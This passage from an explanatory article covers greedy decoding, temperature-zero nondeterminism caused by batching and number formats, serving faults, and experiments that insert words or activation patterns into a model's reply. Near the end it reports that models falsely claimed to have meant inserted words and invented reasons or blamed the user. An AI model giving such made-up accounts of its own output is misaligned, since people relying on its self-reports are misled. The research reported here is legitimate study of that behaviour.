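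Current reasoning models write out their reasoning without such help, so the original problem is largely solved. But the first token can still affect how long the reasoning is. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that reasoning about school-level mathematics problems usually began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and was much longer after "Okay" or "Alright". The difference remained when the researchers chose the first token themselves, so the token was at least partly responsible for it.

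A near tie between "Okay" and "To" would look harmless to anyone reading token probabilities, since both are acceptable ways to begin. But greedy decoding would always pick the slightly more likely one, so a tiny change in the probabilities could switch the model from long reasoning to short.

A training experiment in *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) shows how much can depend on these early choices. Reward training raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 9.4 to 63.4 percent in 25 steps. A method that updated the model on only about 40 forking tokens per step reached 63.6 percent. Of the answers this method corrected, 38 percent diverged from the original response within the first tenth, mostly because different opening tokens stopped the model from repeating the problem. Such a large gain in so few steps suggests that the model could already solve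 many of these problems, and that greedy decoding had been choosing the wrong opening.

### Greedy and sampled accuracy

Recent comparisons of greedy decoding and sampling have found anything from no difference to a large one. On the short arithmetic problems described earlier, Grover found almost no difference for the two post-trained models and a small advantage for greedy decoding with the base model. The table adds results for longer outputs. Its figures are the share of right answers, except in the Gemini row, where they are the share of scripts that ran and produced an object. The sampled figures for *Beyond Sharpening* are for single responses, not votes.

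| Model and task | Greedy | Sampled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3D scripts from text | 69.2% | 69.3% (T = 1.0) | Gao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics with reasoning | 61.7% | 73.3% (T = 0.6) | *Beyond Sharpening* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics with reasoning | 12.7% | 31.5% (T = 0.6) | *Beyond Sharpening* |

Greedy decoding did much worse only for the two small models that reasoned at length. *Beyond Sharpening* attributes this to loops and to responses that reached the length limit before giving an answer. In a further test with the DeepSeek model, reward training seemed to improve accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but when the researchers forced an answer at the length limit, the change was between −0.9 and +1.5 points. Unfinished responses can thus distort a score, and a low greedy score can mean that the model often failed to finish rather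 than that its likeliest answers were wrong.

Song and colleagues' finding that greedy decoding generally did better than sampling is consistent with these results. On any one question, greedy decoding is either right or wrong, while the average accuracy of single samples equals the model's total probability of a right answer. In the example with three methods, if R is correct, greedy decoding scores 0 percent and sampling averages 45 percent. If P is correct, greedy decoding scores 100 percent and sampling averages 22 percent. Which decoding method scores higher on a benchmark depends on how often the greedy path leads to the right answer. On most short tasks, it does so often enough for greedy decoding to beat sampling, which adds chance errors.

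Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that greedy output represents the model well. Two methods can each be right on 70 percent of questions and still disagree on many of them.

For short outputs, a simple check can show that the greedy text is also the likeliest text and gives the likeliest answer. If its probability is above 0.5 (a sum of token logprobs above −0.69), no other text or answer can be more probable. The 14-token reply about the blue heart emoji passes, with a probability of 0.72, but the greedy text in the example with three methods, at 0.22, does not. Failing the check doesn't prove that the greedy output, the likeliest text and the likeliest answer differ, since many wordings of one answer may share the probability.

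This gives a fairly clear division between tasks:

- When the whole output is one token from a fixed set, such as a multiple-choice letter, greedy decoding always returns the likeliest answer. The user still needs the probabilities to see whether it won by a wide margin or a narrow one.
- For short factual answers, classifications and simple extraction, greedy output is usually a fair summary, and the 0.5 check can often confirm it.
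- When a model reasons at length, the check is useless. Even if every token has a probability of 0.99, a text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004. A vote over complete samples is the better guide to the model's likeliest answer.
- For stories, biographies and other open-ended requests, there may be no dominant answer to find. Greedy output is one possible response, and several samples give a better picture of what the model tends to write.

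## What temperature zero gives on real systems

Real systems often vary from run to run at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws and the three-method model of the previous section would give the same text every time. According to *GYROval* (2026), Anthropic's documentation warns that identical requests at temperature zero may produce different outputs. The logits can change slightly between runs, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change can decide which one ranks highest.

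### How rounding changes the top token

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives the example of a format that keeps three significant digits, which stores the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each addition can lose digits, the same numbers can give different totals when added in a different order.

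Suppose a model uses this three-digit format and computes the logit of "Monday" by adding 9.00 and four terms of 0.004. The logit of "Tuesday" is 9.01 regardless of the order of addition.

| Order of addition | "Monday" | "Tuesday" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the small terms to 9.00 one at a time | 9.00 | 9.01 | Tuesday |
| Add the small terms together, then add 9.00 | 9.02 | 9.01 | Monday |

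In the first order, each addition gives 9.004, which rounds back to 9.00. In the second, the small terms add up to 0.016 before the large one is added, and 9.016 rounds to 9.02. If no other token has a noticeable probability, "Monday" has a probability of 0.4975 in the first case and 0.5025 in the second. This change of half a percentage point would hardly affect sampling at T = 1, but it makes greedy decoding choose a different word. After the Sunday prompt, where the logit of "Monday" is 2.89 above the others, the same change would not affect the greedy choice.

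The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, on chips with many cores that work in parallel. If a batch is large enough to keep every core busy, each core can compute all the sums for one request. Otherwise, the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. The number of other requests that arrive at the same moment, which a user can't see or control, can therefore change the logits.

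Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes the variation in outputs at temperature zero to changes in batch size. For the computations that produce the logits, it rejects the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time, and a server that receives the same set of requests gives the same outputs. The company's remedy is *batch-invariant* software, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size.

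### One prompt, 1,000 runs

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. A user who ran the prompt once and treated the result as the model's one greedy answer would have had a text that appeared in fewer than 8 percent of runs.

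All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 responses were identical from start to finish.

Consistency made the system slower. In a separate test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short responses with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a similar consistent mode for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. One test mixed prompts of different lengths and ran 50 trials. Normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the consistent mode always produced one.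 The consistent mode took 34 percent longer on average. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility, so ordinary services have little reason to switch it on.

This mode can also make sampling repeatable. It computes the random draws from a *seed*, a number the user supplies, so the same prompt, seed and temperature give the same text. Repeatable output therefore doesn't require greedy decoding, provided the software keeps the logits fixed.

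### Number formats and reasoning models

The size of rounding errors depends on how many digits the software keeps. Most systems run models in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format that uses 7 bits for the digits of a number. *Float16* uses 10 and *float32* uses 23, and each extra bit halves the distance between neighbouring numbers the format can represent.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across these set-ups on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test.

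| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, float32 | Response length, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

The first two models write out long reasoning, and their results varied much more. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how often the top two tokens in reasoning are nearly tied. Length must also contribute, because a longer response gives two runs more places to diverge and more text in which to differ afterwards. The researchers let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the other two only 2,048.

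On AIME, 9.2 points is about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the first model's responses in bfloat16 differed between set-ups for more than 90 percent of problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, though, so the different responses were about equally accurate on average. In float32, responses differed for only 2.2 percent of problems.

Yuan and colleagues also show the probabilities at one point where two runs split:

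| Token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

A single rounding step can account for the whole difference between the two columns. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logit of "know" is lowered by 0.125 and the others are left unchanged, the first column matches the second to within about 0.01 percentage points.

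Running everything in float32 roughly doubles memory use and time. The researchers' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but does each calculation in float32. It used 34 percent less memory than full float32, and responses differed on fewer than 3.4 percent of the MATH500 problems.

### Unstable output as a sign of a near tie

Rounding changes logits by similar amounts whether or not the model is sure, but it changes probabilities much more when the model is unsure. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying sets of other requests and compared the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The pattern was the same for models from four developers and on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

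The softmax formula explains it. For a small change in one token's logit,

change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in logit

A change of 0.125 in the logit moves a probability of 0.50 by about 0.03, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how unstable a text is.

Changes in the chosen token, or *token flips*, follow the same pattern. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the tokens that five open models chose at different batch sizes with those from a fixed reference computation. The paper counted tokens only up to the first difference, because after that the model is continuing a different text. Between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens flipped. For four of the models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates.

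Such rates add up over a long response. If each token had an independent 0.48 percent chance of flipping, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, a 500-token response would have about a 91 percent chance of at least one flip.

Chu and colleagues predicted where flips would happen from the gap between the top two logits, which equals the gap between their logprobs. Their system generates text the usual fast way, recomputes a token by a consistent method whenever the gap is below a threshold, and replaces the token if the results differ. This made the whole text repeatable, with 18.6 percent of tokens recomputed for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model.

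But most near ties do not flip. For Llama, the system recomputed nearly 40 times as many tokens as flipped. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same in a small Qwen model running in float16. All 62 flips occurred where the logit gap was below 0.05, but only 4.4 percent of the tokens with a gap that small flipped.

These results suggest that when two runs at temperature zero give different texts, the model was probably in a near tie at the first token where they differ. Later differences are weaker evidence of a near tie, since by then the model is continuing from different text. Comparing runs can be useful when a system doesn't provide token probabilities. When it does, the margin between the top two probabilities shows a near tie in a single run.

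But a near tie doesn't always mean the model is confused. "Know" and "have" were two ways to start the next step, and "Queens" and "New York City" were both correct descriptions of the same place. Any of the five causes of spread described earlier can produce a near tie, so a user still has to check whether the alternatives differ in meaning.

Stable output is even weaker evidence of confidence, because identical answers at temperature zero mostly show that rounding errors are small. Suppose a model gives "Tbilisi" a probability of 0.60 and "Atlanta" 0.40, a logit gap of 0.41. In the Qwen model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested in bfloat16, half of the flips occurred at gaps of 0.125 or less and 95 percent at 0.25 or less. Greedy decoding would therefore answer "Tbilisi" nearly every time, although sampling would produce "Atlanta" in two runs out of five.

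A flip rate measured on one system is a poor guide to another, because results also depend on the set-up. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's results did not depend on batch size when the input was 512 tokens long, but at 256 tokens, more than half of its logit gaps changed slightly with batch size. A developer who tested only the longer input would wrongly conclude that the system was repeatable. Studies also disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect.

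### Training a model to have wider margins

If flips need a near tie, a developer could train the model to have fewer of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + max(0, m − g)

Here g is the gap between the top two logits, and the penalty is zero once g reaches the target gap m. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the logit changes that batching caused, because the top logit could fall by that percentile while the runner-up rose by the same amount.

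They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced flips from 197 to 128, and the share of responses that changed with batch size fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. The remaining flips happened at about the same gaps as before, so near ties became rarer but were no less likely to flip. The penalty didn't help on programming problems, which were not part of the training.

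The penalty widens the gap between the model's top two tokens regardless of which is correct. Wider margins therefore don't show that the model knows more, and this model became slightly less accurate when its margins widened.

### When the software around the model fails

Larger faults can also make a model's output differ from what its training would produce. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and September of that year. The first affected which server handled a request, the second affected the probabilities, and the third affected which token was chosen.

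The routing fault began on August 5, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had persistent problems while others noticed nothing.

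The second problem began on August 25 with a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A change meant to improve speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users writing in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company then added tests for unexpected characters.

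A high token probability is evidence about the model only if the software computed it correctly, so anyone reading token probabilities during this fault could have mistaken a software error for confidence. Greedy decoding would not have helped, because it picks the token with the highest computed probability even when that token is wrong.

The third fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some of the later steps to float32. Because the two formats round differently, these steps could rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token was sometimes lost as a result. Anthropic added a workaround.

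In late August 2025, the company rewrote this part of its software and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. Removing the workaround exposed another fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Any errors were supposed to affect only the least likely candidates, but for some batch sizes the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

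Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for all three models, replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to float32.

In this case, the output could be wrong even if the model's probabilities were right. If the fault drops "Monday" after the Sunday prompt, greedy decoding has to choose "Tuesday" or "Friday", each with a probability of only 0.05. Someone who saw that low number might think the prompt had confused the model, but the distribution is as concentrated as before. Comparing the chosen token with the top candidate would reveal the problem, unless the fault had also removed "Monday" from the list of candidates.

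Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company has fixed these rare faults, but they show why one strange token in one reply is weak evidence about a model. Repeating the request later, or on another company's servers, can help rule out a temporary fault.

### Which systems allow temperature zero

The limits on temperature and logprobs mentioned in the first section differ between companies, and sometimes between services that offer the same model:

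- Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for its newest models, and some values return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. For the earlier Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* specifies a temperature of 1.0 or none. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 imply that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.
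- OpenAI's restriction covers both settings and applies whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering.
- Google has been more permissive. Gao and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature zero in the 3D experiment described earlier. In late 2025, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also offered logprobs.
- Anyone who runs a model with public weights, such as Qwen or Llama, can also choose the number format and the batch size.

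Setting top-k to 1 or top-p close to zero normally has the same effect as greedy decoding, because only the most probable token remains. AWS rules out both for Claude Fable 5, which does not support top-k and requires a top-p of at least 0.99.

A developer can also set the temperature to zero and still get an ordinary sampled response. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. If two responses to the same request differ, the cause may be random sampling, so the difference is no longer a sign of a near tie.

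A fixed seed does not guarantee repeatable output either. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to return the same response when a developer repeats a request with the same seed.

Hidden reasoning makes differences between runs harder to interpret. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model's reasoning mode is always on and that the reasoning text developers receive is empty by default. The near tie that made two answers diverge may therefore have occurred in the hidden reasoning, hundreds of tokens before the first visible difference.

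Some researchers advise against relying on temperature zero even where it is available. *GYROval* cites a warning by Miller that it may only shift the variation in test scores from between repeated answers to between questions. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding turns every chance below one half into 0 and every chance above it into 1, which raises the variance to 1/4. Repeating the test at temperature zero does not reduce this variation, because the model gives the same answers each time.

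Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several responses per question and reporting the average with its margin of error. If there is only enough computing power for one greedy run, they recommend using float32. DeepSeek reports using a temperature of 0.6 rather than zero for its own models.

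## Whether the greedy output is the intended one

Even exact greedy decoding shows only which token the model ranks first at each step, but people who rerun a prompt at temperature zero often conclude that the output is what the model really meant to write. "Meant" can refer to at least four things, and a request for the seahorse emoji shows how they differ. No such emoji exists, but many people are sure they have seen one, and language models often reply as if it existed.

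| Sense of "intended" | When a user asks for the seahorse emoji |
|---|---|
| The token the model ranks first | Another emoji, such as a fish |
| What the model's internal state had prepared | A seahorse emoji |
| What the developers trained the model to do | Explain that there is no such emoji |
| What the user wanted | The emoji, if it exists |

Greedy decoding directly shows only the top-ranked token. We need further evidence to infer from that token what the internal state had prepared, or what the developers or the user wanted.

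Developers usually train models for good sampled output, since reward training adjusts the whole distribution, not just the greedy path. A strong preference can also be a flaw. GPT-4.1 answers "heads" to every coin flip, even though the user asked for a random result, and a rerun at temperature zero would only confirm that preference.

### The unlucky-draw argument

The reasoning behind the temperature-zero rerun has two premises and a conclusion:

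1. An odd output may be an unlucky draw from the model's distribution.
2. Greedy decoding removes the draw.
3. What remains is therefore what the model meant.

A short calculation supports the first premise. Suppose a model writes a 500-token reply, and at every position 0.1 percent of the probability is on tokens that don't fit with the rest. The chance of sampling none of them is 0.999^500, or about 0.61, so about 39 percent of replies contain at least one. The model need not be confused anywhere for this to happen, since sensible tokens have 99.9 percent of the probability at every step.

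How well an unlucky draw explains an odd reply depends on the sampling settings. Suppose the same model also has a real tendency to write something odd in 2 percent of its replies. When it samples from the full vocabulary, unlucky draws affect about 20 times as many replies as the tendency does. With a top-p of 0.95, sampling would normally never reach the stray tokens, and nearly all the odd replies would come from the tendency. Since most systems exclude the least likely tokens, an odd word in a commercial assistant's reply is less likely to be an accident than the 39 percent suggests.

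The second premise is true when the system uses greedy decoding, but the conclusion fails because greedy decoding removes good alternatives along with the stray tokens. After "The meeting is on", the toy model from the first section gives "Monday" a probability of 0.40, "Tuesday" 0.35 and "Friday" 0.25. Greedy decoding always produces "Monday", although the other two days have a combined probability of 0.60. A sampled "Tuesday" is not a mistake, and the model has no single preference for greedy decoding to uncover. If a small change to the prompt moved 0.03 of the probability from "Monday" to "Tuesday", the supposedly intended answer would become "Tuesday", while the mix of sampled replies would hardly change.

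Two large open models show the same contrast in results from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026). Given the prompt "Name a word", Qwen3-235B gave "apple" a probability of 97 percent, while Llama 3.1 405B gave its top token, "Cloud", 18 percent. At temperature zero, the two models would look equally certain, but more than four in five of Llama's sampled answers would start with a token other than "Cloud".

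The argument does support the narrower conclusion that an odd word was an accident if the model gave it very little probability and gave nearly all of the probability to one ordinary word. Rerunning the model greedily from the beginning is a poor way to test this, because the new reply may differ from the original long before the odd word and never reach a point where that word could appear.

### Tracing an odd token

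A better test keeps the text before the odd word fixed. Suppose a recipe from an assistant includes the instruction "Preheat the tractor to 180 degrees", and treat "tractor" as one token. A developer who can read token probabilities can trace it in five steps:

1. Find the first odd token. Later ones may be odd only because they follow it.
2. Read its probability and rank given the exact prompt and reply up to that point, at a temperature of 1 and before any tokens are cut.
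3. Compare it with the greedy choice at the same point.
4. Sample many new continuations from that point, and some complete replies from the beginning.
5. Compare the results with the four patterns below.

| Pattern | The odd token's probability | New samples from that point | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail draw | Tiny, while an ordinary word has a high one | The odd word almost never returns | An unlucky draw |
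| Near tie | Close to that of the top token | Two or more words keep appearing | No single preference |
| Strong preference | High, and ranked first | The odd word nearly always returns | The prompt or the training favours it |
| Serving fault | Inconsistent with the settings, or different on another system | The odd word appears only at certain times or on certain servers | The software failed |

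If "oven" has a probability of 0.98 and "tractor" 0.00001, the recipe says "tractor" because sampling happened to pick a very unlikely token. If "tractor" has 0.90, the developer should look for a cause in the prompt, such as an earlier message about farm machinery. A near tie between "oven" at 0.45 and "grill" at 0.40 would be harmless in many recipes.

The sampling settings help to distinguish an unlikely random draw from a serving fault. With a top-p of 0.95, the probability of "oven" alone passes the threshold, so every other token is excluded and sampling could not have picked "tractor". Either the settings were not what the developer thought, or the serving software had a fault like the ones in Anthropic's postmortem.

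New samples are useful even when the probabilities are visible, because a model can express the same odd idea in different words. "Tractor", "harvester" and "plough" might each have a low probability but a significant combined one. When a system doesn't show its probabilities, samples are the only evidence. If the odd idea appears in none of 50 new samples, its rate is probably below 6 percent, which rules out a strong preference for it, though the model may still produce it occasionally.

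The model sometimes goes wrong before the first token that looks odd. If the recipe had earlier drifted to "On the farm", and "farm" was the improbable word, "tractor" might have been quite likely by the time it appeared. So it helps to check the tokens before the odd one for low probabilities.

The tokens after it need care as well, because an unexpected token can itself spread out the next distribution. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this in Llama-3.1-70B. They took a fixed text, added one token of a chosen rank from the model's own distribution, and measured the entropy of the distribution that followed. The change was roughly linear:

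(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b

H is the entropy before the added token, and H′ is the entropy after it. S is the added token's *surprise*, the negative logarithm of its probability. Since H is the average surprise of a sampled token, (S − H) / H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, relative to H. This is 0.28 for "Friday" after the meeting prompt and 6.6 for "Friday" after "The day after Sunday is", where its probability is 0.05.

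The sensitivity, a, was similar for the assistant and the base model. The constant b was near zero for ordinary web text and strongly negative in the chat format, so in a chat, entropy fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected. A more surprising token raised it again. When the researchers directly altered the network's internal representation of surprise, entropy rose or fell accordingly, which is good evidence that surprise is a cause of changes in entropy.

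The word "tractor" may therefore have caused the high entropy just after it. A developer who looked only at that point could wrongly conclude that the prompt had confused the model.

### The missing seahorse emoji

The procedure can classify an output as a strong preference even when the model's internal state represented a different one. Theia Vogel's 2025 blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* studies such a case. There is no seahorse emoji, and a formal proposal for one failed in 2018. In a passage that *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes, Vogel suggested that models may have learned from people to believe that one exists, or may have generalised from the many other sea animals that do have an emoji.

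Vogel used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final scoring step to its middle layers to see which tokens score highest there. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits Brian Huang with an explanation of what goes wrong. To write an emoji, the network has to build a vector close to the one for that emoji's token or tokens. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The final step then compares this vector with those of the existing tokens, and none of them matches.

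In a toy version, each vector has three numbers, which stand for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji". Suppose the network has produced the vector (3, 2, 4).

| Token | Vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 7 | 0.67 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 6 | 0.24 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.09 |

A seahorse emoji, at (1, 1, 1), would have scored 9 and received 83 percent of the probability. No such emoji exists, so greedy decoding outputs the fish emoji. The fish is the top-ranked token, and a rerun at temperature zero would produce it again, but the prepared vector also has a large "horse" component that the fish emoji lacks.

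After the model writes the fish, it processes it as input, and the mismatch can affect what it writes next. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes ChatGPT repeatedly correcting itself in a long reply full of different emojis. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, so the failure is not inevitable. It depends on whether a model has learned that the emoji does not exist.

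### Words that a model did not choose

The seahorse case suggests that "what the internal state had prepared" is a real property of a model, separate from its top-ranked token. The most direct test of whether models make use of it comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. It has four steps:

1. The prompt shows a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind.
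2. Lindsey writes the model's reply for it, using a random word such as "bread".
3. The next message asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. In some trials, Lindsey also adds a pattern of activity for "bread" to the network while it processes the original sentence, before the inserted reply.

The pattern is the network's activity when a prompt asks about bread, minus its average activity for other words. Adding this pattern changes the model's internal state but not the text of the conversation.

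Without the added pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 typically replied that the word was an accident. With it, the model often replied that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Using 50 random pairs of sentence and word, Lindsey compared adding no pattern, a pattern for the inserted word, and, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, a pattern for some other word. The matching pattern clearly made the model call the word an accident less often, but only in layers slightly past the middle of the network.

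Adding the pattern after the inserted word, while the model processed the question about it, had no similar effect, so the model's answer depended on its state before the word appeared. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one.

An inserted random word is much like one sampled from the extreme tail of the model's distribution, so the model's usual reply that it was an accident is reasonable. But after the pattern was added, the model wrongly replied that it had intended a word Lindsey had chosen. Asking a model whether it intended a word is therefore no substitute for checking the word's probability.

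On a more charitable reading, the model's answer may have been accurate about its altered state. Lindsey notes that the patterns come from moments when the model was about to talk about the concept, so adding one may have made "bread" a word the model would actually have written. Measuring the probability of "bread" with and without the pattern would help settle this.

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights are public. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as describing haggis. They started the model's answer to the open request with "Haggis is", let the model continue, and had it judge whether someone else had written the opening.

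As a network processes text, it stores information about each token that later steps use. The researchers replaced the information stored for the open request with the information stored for the request about haggis. Before the swap, the model gave the correct answer, that someone else had written the opening, a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five kinds of topic. After the swap, that probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

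A swap could also make the model deny writing an opening that it had in fact written. This worked for all eight topics tested, though the best moment for the swap varied. It worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model compares the stored request with the answer only when it has to give a verdict.

The same study offers some support for the unlucky-draw argument. Across 50 samples for each open request, the assistant concentrated on its most common topic far more than the base model did. In all eight cases, openings that departed from the assistant's usual plan raised the entropy of the rest of its answer. So an assistant can have a fairly settled topic before it writes the first token, and an improbable opening can then lead it away from that topic. For requests like these, the greedy output is likely to match the plan, but only because the distribution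 was already concentrated.

### What models write about altered text

Models rarely identify such changes to their output correctly unless asked about them directly. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) had 19 open models answer 100 factual questions with greedy decoding. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from that word. Each model completed 10,100 trials.

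For all 19 models, the average surprise of the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than the average for an unaltered answer. The comparison is rough because it sets eight tokens against a whole answer. The share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1 to 46 percent. Fewer than 0.1 percent said that a word had been replaced.

When models did comment, they usually gave a false explanation. After the program inserted "rowboat", Qwen2.5-72B apologised and claimed to have meant "That's all!" Another Qwen model blamed a typing error by the user. The size of the shift in probabilities did not predict how often a model commented either. gpt-oss-20B, which had the largest rise in surprise, flagged an odd word in 13 percent of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, whose rise was a third as large, did so in 46 percent.

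Larger models may be better at recognising inserted text when asked about it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that argued against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. When asked afterwards, the model identified 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on the type, and raised no false alarms. Detection depended mainly on whether the style matched the model's own. A model can therefore recognise foreign text from surface cues, without using any record of what it had been about to write.

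### Criticism of these tests

Most of the criticism concerns a different experiment by Lindsey. He tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its network, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the released Claude models reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

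Lederman and Mahowald repeated this test with 821 concepts. They counted only coherent replies, because strong injections often produced nonsense. Rates varied with the layer that received the injection:

| Model | Detected an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

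Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 percent were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without having access to what it is. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because at many layers the models were just as likely to report that a different model had received an injection. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen reported in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

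The forum post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports failing to reproduce the result on the same Llama model when success requires both noticing the injection and naming it. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies, which may explain part of the difference.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a more basic objection. The study added a third condition, which left the network alone but made the prompt strange. Three open models could not reliably tell this from an injection, so the paper concludes that they may have been detecting anomalies in general rather than inspecting their own states. It also argues that using an internal state is not enough to count as introspection, because every computation in a network uses internal states. To show introspection, a study would have to find a separate process that monitors the others.

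This objection has less force against the inserted-word experiment. General anomaly detection does not easily explain why the verdict changed mainly when the added pattern matched the word and came before it, since the word was equally strange in all three conditions. Singh and colleagues' second point still applies, because the model may have used the stored pattern as it would use any other information. But someone tracing an odd token needs to know only whether the earlier state favoured the word, regardless of whether this counts as introspection.

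### When the probabilities move but the answer does not

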